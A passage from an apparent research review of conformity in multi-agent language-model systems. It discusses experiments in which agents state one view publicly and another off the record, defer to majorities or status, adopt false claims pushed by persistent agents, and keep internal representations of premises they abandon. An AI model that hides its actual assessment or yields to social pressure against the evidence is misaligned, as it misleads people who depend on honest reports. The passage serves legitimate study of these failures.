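The researchers wrote the scenarios to produce a conflict, and some of the wording comes close to supplying the result. In the policy director's prompt, the director would be inclined to wait if the decision rested purely on policy design and accountability. The manager's prompt has a similar sentence about documented evidence. Each sentence gives the agent a private view and implies that the real decision might depend on something else. But the manuscript scenario has no such sentence and produced the most divergence of the three, so this wording can't be the main cause.

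The fixed order of the four outputs is less of a problem because each output came from a separate call to the model and the off-the-record answers never entered its memory, so a private answer could not influence the public statement that followed it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) instead has the agent write a private line and a public line in the same reply.

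From the second round on, agents answering off the record could see what they had said in public, but agents answering in public never saw what they had said off the record. This may be why agents so often began their off-the-record answers by explaining a public concession.

Asking for a confidential remark may also prompt agents to confess something, since people who speak off the record in stories usually have something to reveal. The baseline partly addresses this concern, because agents there received the same request and seldom took a different side. But they also had less to confess, so the gap between public and confidential answers might have appeared only when the request was combined with pressure.

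In one answer from a role-supporting condition, the confidential setting changed how the agent presented its position but not the position itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the manager, opposed the promotion both in public and off the record, but it began its off-the-record statement "Free from the potential career risk" of opposing the senior leader.

The surveys suggest that forcing agents to choose between two options also magnified the difference between their public and off-the-record answers. Under pressure, the targeted agents rated the social and professional risks higher off the record than in public, but by an average of only 0.13 points on a scale from −2 to 2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was about 0.65 points. Averaging over many questions and models hides some strong reactions, but a modest change in emphasis may often have been enough to flip a yes-or-no decision. Agents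 sometimes expressed their doubts in public too. DeepSeek's policy director endorsed the climate bill but insisted that its support depended on a commitment to binding enforcement.

### A secret ballot instead of a confidential remark

A secret vote hides an agent's choice without asking the agent to comment on the secrecy. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a secret vote to distinguish conforming to win approval from being persuaded by evidence. Each model played a member of a group of 20 voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, the researchers gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. The model then voted without explaining its choice.

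In one version, the ballot was secret. In another, everyone would see each member's name and vote. If C is the share of votes that follow the colleagues, the effect of the audience is

C(named) − C(secret)

The subtraction removes the effects of any general tendency to copy others and of the reasonable belief that a majority vote should reflect what people want. The remaining conformity comes from normative influence and is called *normative conformity*.

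To measure informational influence, the researchers varied what the colleagues knew. In one version, the colleagues had inspected the room and noted its lighting and wall colour, so their opinions were some evidence about which fruit would look better. In the other, they had not seen the room. The researchers made two further comparisons under the named ballot, varying whether the vote would count in the agent's performance review and whether the colleagues were regular teammates or people the agent would never work with again.

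The study covered six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models conformed more if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the vote would count in its review. The four other models that responded to the review were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger Llama, and the same five models conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room. All of these except the larger Llama also conformed more when the relationship would continue. The larger Llama could not, because it already followed its colleagues every time. The smaller Llama responded to none of these changes.

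The contrast between the ballots is good evidence that an audience matters, because the two prompts differed by one sentence and the vote counted equally in both. It also avoids the main weakness of the off-the-record channel, which is that the model can write a dramatic confession. The evidence on evaluation is harder to interpret. The models were told that the vote would be used in a performance review, but not what the reviewer would reward, which might have been independence. The models that conformed more behaved as if agreement was the safer choice, but the experiment can't show whether this came from a belief about the reviewer or a learned association between being assessed and fitting in.

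The agents also had little at stake in the choice of fruit. The prompt assigned a preference without giving a reason for it, so even a slight tendency to conform could outweigh it. The researchers repeated each condition 120 times, but ran three of the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output nearly every time. For those models, the repeats show consistent answers to one prompt but are weak evidence of whether the models would conform on a different question or with different wording.

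Bito and colleagues also tested whether agents follow people who have influence over others. Some prompts included a record of earlier meetings in which colleagues backed one speaker and the group adopted that speaker's proposals. Four of the six models followed this speaker more readily than someone not in the record. The researchers then gave a different speaker a shirt of the same colour as the influential speaker's. Three models conformed more when the shirt matched, one conformed less, and two never conformed with either shirt. An agent might follow a popular speaker to win the group's approval or because past success suggests good judgment, and the first result doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Shirt colour is not evidence of good judgment, but its effect was inconsistent across models.

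Finally, the researchers looked inside the larger Llama model. At each layer *l* of the network, they recorded its internal state just before it answered, and calculated

Δh(l) = h_with(l) − h_without(l)

once for adding the named ballot and once for adding the colleagues' knowledge of the room. The two changes pointed in broadly opposite directions up to about layer 25, and became much more alike in the last five layers. This is weak evidence for two mechanisms of conformity. One comparison changes a sentence about voting and the other a sentence about a room, and a model would represent those differently even if it yielded to both kinds of influence in the same way.

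### Why a promotion hint failed to sway the auditors

These results seem to conflict with the audit experiment, in which hints of promotion or a job made agents less willing to change their estimates. A tenure decision or a performance review made other agents more agreeable.

Professional norms explain part of the difference. Auditors have explicit rules about independence, and an unsupported opinion gives them no reason to change a figure. No standards applied to the fruit vote, and in the debates both options were respectable. An academic who gives way to a senior coauthor can present the delay as rigour, and a policy director can present an endorsement as unity.

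Wang's results only partly support this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 escalated 97 per cent of cases after the client hinted at a job, but 19 per cent after the partner hinted at promotion, which is in line with the profession's code. Norms therefore explain its frequent escalation after the client's hint well, but explain its firmness with the partner less well.

The experiments also presented the incentives differently. In the audit, the person demanding a new estimate mentioned the reward in the same message, which made it look like an improper offer. In the debates, the tenure decision was part of the agent's situation, and in the fruit vote, the performance review was a rule of the meeting. Nobody offered the agents anything in those two experiments, so they had less reason to be suspicious.

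The debates also made the pressure to agree more explicit. The junior academic knew that the senior coauthor disapproved of rushed papers, and the policy director knew that neglecting unity would probably lose the organisation its funding. The auditor never learned whether the partner rewarded agreement. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the reviewer's wishes were just as vague in the fruit vote and most models conformed anyway. But those models had no evidence to defend, whereas the auditors had a calculated range and usually good reasons to stay near it.

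The findings also conflict less when similar conditions are compared. An engagement partner has power over an associate even without mentioning promotion, so the partner's challenge without the hint may be the closer match to the pressure in the debates. That challenge did move the estimates in most settings. If so, the hint repeated what the agent already knew about the partner's power, while adding praise and a reason to be wary. This explanation fits Claude Sonnet 5.5, which yielded far more to the partner than to a colleague, but not most of the GPT-6 settings, in which the partner and the colleague had similar effects.

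The studies also measured different things. The debates compared a public answer with an off-the-record one given on the same turn, while the audit recorded only how far an estimate moved after a challenge. An auditor who refused to change the file might have given a different answer in confidence, but the audit would not have recorded it.

Newer models may behave differently. No model took part in more than one of the three studies, and the audit used the most recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. Humans can show this kind of resistance too. Wang cites a study in which career concerns made human auditors more conservative in their judgments about important clients.

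An experiment could separate two of these explanations by swapping how the two agents learn of their incentives. The auditor's role description would mention the coming promotion round and the partner's say in it, while the partner's message would contain only the challenge. In the manuscript debate, the senior coauthor would ask for a delay and casually add that the tenure committee meets soon. If agents resist because the remark sounds like an improper offer, the auditor should yield more than before and the junior academic should yield less. If the rules of the profession matter more, the auditor should still resist and the academic should still yield.

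## Experiments on mistaken beliefs about what a group privately thinks

In the debates and the fruit vote, each agent's prompt included what its colleagues wanted. In most working groups, an agent would have to infer this from what the others say. If it infers wrongly, it may give up a sound view to match a consensus that doesn't exist, and the group could settle on a decision that none of its members would have made alone. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, PHANTOM-BENCH, to measure how often this happens.

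### Four agents and a set of scripted comments

PHANTOM-BENCH has 480 scenarios about financial compliance, content moderation, hiring, health privacy and workplace safety. In each one, four agents running on the same model decide whether to proceed with a case, block it, or defer it for review. One decision is correct on the facts, and another, the *phantom target*, is plausible but wrong. In one scenario, a new client wants to move $5 million through several newly created anonymous wallets. The paperwork is complete but the explanation is vague, so the correct decision is to defer, and the phantom target is to proceed.

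The agents face every scenario under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent sees besides the case |
|---|---|
| Private | Nothing |
| Ambiguous comments | Remarks by other agents that lean towards the phantom target without stating a vote |
| Neutral comments | Remarks that favour no decision, such as that there are several factors to consider |
| Explicit vote | A statement that most of the other agents support the phantom target |
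| Private decisions revealed | The ambiguous comments, plus what the other three agents decided in the private condition |

In the transfer scenario, one ambiguous comment is that the client has "checked the boxes" on the paperwork. In this condition alone, each agent also guesses what the others privately believe. The agents never learn the correct answer, even when they see one another's private decisions.

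The researchers scripted all the comments in advance, so the comments are not based on what the agents decided in private. The agents also have no status incentive, because nobody ranks them, remembers their answers or rewards them for agreeing. The only sign of an audience is that the output format labels the answer a "public decision". The benchmark therefore tests second-order beliefs, which an agent needs to manage its status, but not whether the agent seeks status.

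### Measuring the failures

Three of the benchmark's measures matter most here. The *private-public gap* is the share of agents who are right in private minus the share who are right after the ambiguous comments. The *collective failure rate* is the share of scenarios in which at least three of the four agents are right in private but at most one is right after the comments. The *error in perceived group belief* is the share of guesses that differ from the private majority among the other three agents, excluding cases where those three have no majority.

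Suppose a firm asks a hospital for patient records and its consent form is incomplete. The correct decision is to defer, but the comments lean towards proceeding.

| Agent | Private decision | Decision after comments | Guess about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defer | Proceed | Proceed |
| 2 | Defer | Proceed | Defer |
| 3 | Defer | Defer | Proceed |
| 4 | Block | Proceed | Proceed |

Three of the four agents are right in private and one is right after the comments, so the gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the scenario counts as a collective failure. For every agent, most of the other three privately chose to defer, but agents 1, 3 and 4 guessed otherwise, so the error in perceived group belief is 0.75.

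The ambiguous comments made all nine models in the study less accurate. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Right in private | Right after comments | Collective failures | Misjudged the group | Right after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 55.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 64.9% | 80.4% |
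| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 73.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 9.8% | 66.6% | 78.7% |

### Did the mistaken beliefs cause the failures?

Models that misjudged the group more often tended to have fewer collective failures. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.7. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, misjudged the group far more often than Qwen-2.5-7B but had less than a third as many collective failures. These figures do not support the natural explanation that collective failures occur because agents misread the group and then follow their misreading. However, nine models are too few to establish a general rule, and a pattern between models may not hold within each one.

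Totals like these also can't show whether the errors and the failures occurred together. In the hospital example, agent 2 guessed correctly but abandoned its view, while agent 3 guessed wrongly and kept it. If they had swapped guesses, every agent that ended up wrong would have misjudged the group, and the only one that stayed right would have judged it correctly. That pattern would fit the causal explanation, but all three measures would be the same. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

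After the ambiguous comments, Qwen-2.5-7B chose the phantom target in 59.4 per cent of cases but guessed that the others privately favoured it in only 43.8 per cent. In at least 15 per cent of cases, it therefore chose the phantom target while reporting that the group privately favoured something else. Gemini-3.5-Flash attributed the phantom target to the group in 65.8 per cent of cases but chose it in only 19.9 per cent, so it usually noticed which target the comments suggested and didn't choose it.

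Sheshanarayana and colleagues do describe one scenario in which agents misjudged the others' private views and also acted against their own. All four Qwen-2.5-32B agents privately chose to defer a content-moderation case, then chose to proceed after the comments and guessed that the others privately wanted to proceed. However, the output format put the decision before the guess, so the agents may have fitted the guess to the decision.

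The belief errors may not be errors of reasoning either. The prompt asked what the other agents privately believed "based only on their public comments", and the researchers had written those comments to suggest the phantom target. An agent that understood the hints would name that target and be marked wrong, because the private decisions came from a separate run in which no agent had seen any comments. Gemini-3.5-Flash was wrong 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for random guessing among three options. A model that was good at picking up hints would also do worse than chance.

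The comments may simply have persuaded some agents. Several contain arguments about the case, for example that unusual transaction patterns are normal in the client's line of business. The neutral comments contain none, which could explain why they had so little effect. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the phantom target in 6.5 per cent of cases after neutral comments, 19.4 per cent after ambiguous ones and 15.1 per cent after an explicit vote. The explicit vote gives no reasons, so the 15.1 per cent figure is better evidence of deference to a majority, though a majority's opinion is also some evidence about the right answer.

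Llama-3.1-8B needs a different explanation, because neutral comments lowered its accuracy to 57.2 per cent, slightly below the 59.8 per cent after ambiguous ones. Any added remarks from colleagues seem to have reduced its accuracy, regardless of their slant.

### What revealing private decisions repairs

When the agents could see one another's private decisions, most of those that had been right in private and wrong after the comments returned to the right answer. The share was 99.6 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 100 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B, but only 62.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, whose overall accuracy fell further after the private decisions were shown.

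Most of the private decisions were correct, so revealing them also gave agents evidence about the right answer. Four copies of one model tend to decide alike, so an agent that ignored the case and copied the majority of its colleagues would score about as well as the group had in private. For eight of the nine models, accuracy after the reveal was within two percentage points of private accuracy. This could reflect either such copying or the cure for pluralistic ignorance that the economic theory recommends, in which people speak up once they learn that others agree with them.

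To separate the two explanations, the researchers could add a condition in which each agent sees the same three decisions, attributed to outsiders who had judged the same case. The agents would then have the same evidence about the right answer without learning anything about their own group. If just as many recovered, correcting their beliefs about the group would not explain the recovery.

Private views had a much weaker effect in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, where agents discussed whether to support a policy, a question with no correct answer. The prompts gave 16 of the 20 agents in each group a private objection to the policy. After the discussion, these dissenters estimated what share of the group privately opposed it. The true figure was 80 per cent, but the average estimates were 66 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 for GPT-4o and 42 for Kimi-K2.7. These errors are more convincing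 than those in PHANTOM-BENCH because the agents were judging a live discussion in which the others really were hiding their views.

One participant then spoke up against the policy. In one version it only voiced its own concerns, in another it said that several people had privately shared them, and in a third it announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent of the group opposed. The table shows how often open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points:

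| What the participant said | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have concerns" | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several others share them | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| A poll found 80% opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The accurate figure worked less well than the vague hint in every model that responded at all. The agents may have doubted the poll because only one colleague reported it. The dissenters' prompts also told them to fit in, and a poll does not change that instruction. The scoring counted neutral statements as conformity, so it may have missed some agents that softened their position. Even so, correct information about private views is evidently not always enough to make agents voice their own.

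### Film ratings and the spiral of silence

Mistaken beliefs about what a group thinks can also reinforce themselves. In her 1974 theory of the spiral of silence, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think their view is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the view seem rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet too.

In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern by having 100 agents rate a film from 1 to 10, one after another. They varied whether each agent saw the average of the earlier ratings and whether it had a persona with its own background and interests. The six models were small or mid-sized, including GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

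To track the majority, the researchers counted ratings of 6 or more as positive and the rest as negative, and tested whether the larger side's share of the ratings so far grew over time. To measure consensus, they checked how tightly the last 30 ratings clustered. The four conditions produced different patterns:

| | Saw the average rating | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Had a persona** | Early disagreement gave way to a growing majority and clustered ratings | Ratings stayed varied, with no trend |
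| **Had no persona** | Ratings settled on one side at the start and stayed there | Ratings were nearly identical, with a bias towards positive ones |

Zhong and colleagues say that a spiral of silence occurs when agents have both a persona and the average. One of their two trend measures, Spearman's rank correlation, is poor evidence for this because it was close to 1 both when the majority was growing and when the ratings barely changed. The other, the Mann–Kendall statistic, was near zero when the ratings were static and tended to be positive when agents had both a persona and the average, so the majority does seem to have grown.

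The experiment could not show agents staying silent, because the prompt required a number from every agent. The researchers measured convergence among the public ratings but took no private ratings to compare them with.

The growing majority can also be explained without fear of isolation. The average appeared among the facts about the film, after its title, genres and plot, as "Movie average rating". The prompt didn't mention other agents or anyone who would see the answer. A film's average rating is reasonable evidence of its quality, and giving it some weight is enough to produce a growing majority. Suppose an agent's own taste suggests a 5 and the average is 7. If the agent gives the two equal weight, it answers 6 and moves from the negative side to the positive one. This higher rating also keeps the average up for the next agent. Zhong and colleagues themselves conclude that the pattern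 can arise without emotional drive.

A study of silence has to let agents stay silent, as *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did in simulated town hall meetings about a solar power mandate. Before each turn, every agent rated how hostile the opinion climate was to its view and how risky it would be to speak, and said whether it wanted to speak. When an agent's combined score for these pressures was 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, its odds of saying it wanted to speak were about a quarter as high. The theory predicts this result, but the agents wrote the ratings and the decision in the same structured reply. A model that has just described speaking as risky is likely to add that it does not want to speak, whether or not the risk influenced it.

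### Counting agents' votes

In PHANTOM-BENCH, revealing the agents' private decisions restored accuracy to its starting level but did not raise it further. This may be the paper's most useful result for a system that combines the votes of several agents. A group that counted its private votes at the outset would have done as well without the comments or the later disclosure. The votes should be collected before any discussion, because discussion can also corrupt private answers. In *Believed but Not Said*, agents privately gave an attacker's false answer 51.6 per cent of the time.

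Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the group is right. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct, first independently and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

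When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose 79.6 per cent as much as when they saw the others' verdicts, so social influence was not the main reason for the increase. These figures come from the less contested cases, because Shu dropped any case in which a judge gave an unreadable answer, which happened mostly when the panel was divided. They still suggest keeping each agent's first answer, since even reconsidering in private can remove useful disagreement.

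Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with the same number of rounds of solitary reflection to control for the effect of agents reconsidering their answers. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. It was only slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' initial answers, by about one point in two of the three models.

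Discussion is more valuable when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence, because no vote can draw on facts that most of the voters lack. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* derives a condition for when talking can rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. The share of occasions on which agents hide their disagreement with the visible majority must be below

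c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents who encounter dissent move to the correct answer, and *a* is how often an agent that publicly follows the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer. If γ is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, discussion can help only if agents hide their disagreement less than 60 per cent of the time. In experiments with nine models, telling agents to state their honest view increased the benefit of discussion, and telling them to value cohesion reduced it. A group can therefore record private votes before discussion, encourage open disagreement during it, and check any change of answer.

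Private votes have a weakness of their own, which is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges (k = 9) whose errors have an average correlation of φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The four agents in a PHANTOM-BENCH group are copies of one model, so their errors are probably even more closely correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, their four private votes would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent votes.

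## What a private answer measures

Collecting private votes before a discussion is useful only if those votes reflect what the agents concluded from the evidence. But the prompt that asks for a private answer also shapes it. When the junior academic agent argued off the record for submitting the paper, it was responding to a request for an off-the-record statement while playing someone with a tenure case.

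### Three ways to read the same answer

The answer may report a judgment that the agent would also rely on in other tasks. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have anything that stable. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

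log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β are fitted separately for each question. For the most capable models, *z* ranked the withheld answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, while weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A plain question can therefore be informative. But none of the 16 questions varied who would see the answer, so the result does not show that a confidential question is more informative than a public one.

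An agent giving a private answer may be performing its character's secret thoughts. In some experiments, the prompt even includes those thoughts. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* gave most agents an objection to a policy in their prompts, then asked them privately what they "TRULY" thought of it. Agents that stated the objection showed that they could repeat their instructions.

A hint about the kind of situation a model is in can change its behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) examines a classic experiment in which people prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains, and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option in both versions if the prompt did not name the experiment. If the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99.4 per cent of the time for gains and 37.5 per cent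 for losses. The effect was larger in newly invented scenarios, so the model was not just recalling a published result. It may have learned how such experiments are supposed to turn out. A request for an off-the-record remark could be a similar cue.

Finally, the difference may come from the wording of the question. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* asks for "your genuine best estimate", while other studies ask for a confidential remark or simply for the answer. In simulated surveys, rewriting a question in the third person changes the responses. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) offers three explanations: the rewording may make the question seem less like an evaluation, reduce the model's tendency to agree with the user, or switch the model from playing a person to predicting a population. The study could not distinguish between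 them, and all three could apply to private questions put to agents.

### Agents that privately accept a claim they do not endorse

Most studies that compare public and private answers find public agreement and private dissent, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse. In each of their conversations, ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, for 16 rounds. After every round, the researchers asked each agent the question in a separate call and kept the reply out of the chat.

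When three of the agents pressed a false claim, the other seven privately gave the false answer in 51.6 per cent of the turns that followed a statement of the claim, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent. Both figures are averages over six models and three sets of questions. When nobody pressed a false claim, only 0.6 per cent of agents ended up with the false answer.

A separate model, acting as a judge, labelled each private answer and each public message. Crossing the two sets of labels gives the following categories, with the share of each row's turns that fell into them:

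| | Rejects the claim publicly | Hedges or ignores it | Endorses it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True answer in private** | Robust correction: 62% | Social accommodation (hedges) or silent knower (ignores): about 36% | Performative endorsement: 2% |
| **False answer in private** | Inconsistent: 7% | Hidden infection: 58% | Full infection: 34% |

Most of the gap between the channels therefore consists of silence and hedging. Agents had to answer the private question but could say whatever they liked in the chat, so an agent could privately name the wrong author and publicly ask what others thought. Since the agent gives no answer in public, this is not strictly a public-private divergence. Even among the 7 per cent who publicly rejected a claim that they privately accepted, some may simply have changed their minds later in the round.

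Huang and colleagues reply that open-ended chat can't explain the whole gap, because agents with the true answer rejected the claim far more often than agents with the false answer endorsed it. That asymmetry is real, but someone who disagrees with a claim has more reason to speak than someone who agrees with what others have already said.

The researchers also checked the judge by having a second model, from a different family, relabel 200 private answers. The two models agreed on 87.5 per cent of them (Cohen's κ = 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Correcting for the disagreements would lower the share of agents that finished with the false answer from 60.5 to 57.8 per cent. The second model did not relabel the public messages, which are harder to classify. The researchers acknowledge that implicit endorsements are easy to miss, so the figure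 of 19.7 per cent may be too low.

Agents were told to answer the private question using their knowledge and the discussion, so a false answer might only have summarised the chat. To test this, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the prompts from saved records and asked the same agents again. When agents had to give the answer they themselves believed, 86.4 per cent of the false answers stayed false and 9.1 per cent became true. The share that stayed false was the same when the record did not show which messages were the agent's own, so the agents were not just being consistent with their earlier remarks.

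Agents could also distinguish their own answer from the group's. Among those that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7 per cent gave the true one as their own. The wording of the question still mattered for some models. Asking for the agent's own belief reduced the final share of false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent for Google's Gemma 4, but barely changed it for Mistral Small 3.2 (66.4 and 66.9 per cent).

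These checks make it unlikely that most agents were summarising the chat. They do not show that the agents were responding to other participants, because repeated text alone can change a model's answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, gave six small open models the same wrong answer several times without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 per cent when asked to double-check. They abandoned 57.4 per cent when the wrong answer was attributed to numbered people, and 79.4 per cent when it was attributed to a panel of experts. Huang and colleagues included the last five rounds of chat with every private question, so repetition alone might account for many of the false answers.

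The change occurred only within the conversation. The model's weights stayed the same, and before the discussion only 0.2 per cent of private answers matched the false claim. If the agents came to believe the claim, that belief was specific to one run of the model and the record it had been given. Smolin and Wilder found similar variation between runs without any social pressure. They had models begin reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for a probability. Differences between these stretches of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers.

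### Why the usual pattern reversed

The junior academic's tenure was at stake, so it had a reason to agree in public that did not apply off the record. In the factual discussions, nobody could promote or punish anyone, and agreement earned no reward, as in PHANTOM-BENCH. But the agents still had a reason to change their private answers, because other participants' confident statements are some evidence about a fact that a model might have wrong. This informational influence should appear in private at least as strongly as in public.

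Huang and colleagues compare their result to research on minority influence, which finds that a persistent minority shifts people's private judgments more than their public behaviour. The comparison only partly fits, because agents that had accepted the claim helped to spread it, and the minority often grew. An agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9 per cent when no other ordinary agent had switched and 66 per cent when at least five had.

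Ordinary agents also adopted the false answer outside a group. When the researchers paired one persistent agent with one ordinary agent, 45.6 per cent of the ordinary agents finished with the false answer, compared with 39.3 per cent when one persistent agent faced nine ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A pair has no majority or minority, so a theory about minorities can't explain the private change in the pairs.

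The ordinary agents' instructions may explain the public restraint even more simply. They encouraged the agents to compare what people had said and to ask follow-up questions, which produces a lot of hedging whether or not an agent worries about how it looks. Nothing in the study suggests that agents kept quiet to protect their standing.

Agents' public statements also predicted their later private answers. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8 per cent of those that endorsed the false claim gave the false answer privately by the end of the round, compared with 1.8 per cent of those that corrected it. Agents that were already wavering may have been more likely to endorse the claim, so researchers would have to assign the public statements to find out whether endorsing it changes an agent's view. If it does, private answers collected after a public discussion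 are not an independent baseline.

### A premise that remains after an agent gives in

Researchers can also look for an agent's private view without asking for it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activations of four open models at the moment an agent adopted the majority's wrong answer.

The researchers used facts that take two steps to work out. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", an agent has to get from the church to Spain, and from Spain to Madrid. The word "Spain" never appears in the discussion. The agent first completes the statement alone. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. If it now answers Rome, the researchers check whether it still represents Spain internally. Capitals make the clearest example, but agents almost never gave in on them, so the results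 come mostly from facts about birthplaces and universities.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and the last list determines the next word. To interpret the list *h* at an earlier layer *l*, Ni and Zou used a method called the Jacobian lens:

word scores = W · norm(J(l) h(l))

J(l) is the average effect that a small change at layer *l* has on the last layer, estimated from ordinary text. W converts the result into a score for each of the at least 128,000 entries in the model's vocabulary. The researchers chose several layers in advance and calculated the share of them at which the unstated intermediate fact was among the 100 highest-scoring entries. They then subtracted the same share for an unrelated place. If Spain were in the top 100 at six of eight layers and Norway at none, the agent would score 0.75.

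They later repeated the experiment with the agent's first answer replaced by a note that it had submitted one. The table shows how often agents gave in, and the average score of those that did:

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
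| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents that gave in still represented the original intermediate fact in three of the four models when the first answer was visible, but barely did so in Llama. When it was hidden, they did so in all four. They could not have worked backwards from a hidden answer, so they must have been able to derive the fact from the question again. The score of 0.85 comes from only 54 agents because so few copies of Qwen3.5-4B gave in.

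When that model could not see its first answer, it gave in on 89 per cent of questions, compared with 8 per cent when it could. The experiment used only facts that the model knew, and it had just answered each question correctly on its own. Its resistance evidently depended on seeing its earlier answer in the transcript. Llama, by contrast, gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Neither result fits well with the idea that an agent holds a settled private conviction and decides whether to voice it.

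Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters, but they define the dissent as a premise the agent represents and do not claim that the agent believes it. The agents that gave in also represented the intermediate fact behind the peers' answer, with average scores of 0.40 and 0.16 in the two Qwen models and 0.21 in Gemma, so an agent might represent both Spain and Italy without accepting either.

To test whether the original premise could still affect the answer, the researchers pushed the agents' internal states towards it. This made the original answer the most likely output in 41 per cent of attempts with Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for an unrelated place. Pushing had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. The researchers chose the most effective push strength after seeing the results, so the Qwen figures are probably somewhat too high.

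The experiment does not show why a model gives in. Its transcripts contain no ranks, rewards or evaluators. A model could give in because it takes three matching answers as evidence, or because it continues the pattern in the text. Showing that it gives in out of concern for status would require separate evidence.

Several parts of the research failed, which limits what the method can show. Ni and Zou first tried to read the agent's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions directly. In a check where a coordinator told agents which letter to report, the method ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so they switched to reading premises. A similar check showed that the new method can also miss what an agent believes. When agents had to state a wrong answer whatever they believed, the score for the original premise was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and no more than 0.04 in the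 other three models. A low score is therefore not evidence that an agent has changed its mind.

An extension to intermediate facts about people failed its preliminary checks, so the researchers never ran the main test. They also expected agents that had answered before, but could not see their answer, to retain the premise more strongly than agents that had never answered, but this was true only of Gemma.

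The internal readings also did not improve group decisions. In unscripted debates between three copies of a model, the researchers compared a vote on the agents' stated answers with a vote on the answers that the lens ranked highest. After the first round of discussion, the vote on stated answers was at least as accurate in all four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was 76 per cent accurate, against 71 per cent for the vote based on the lens.

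### Whether internal readings reveal beliefs

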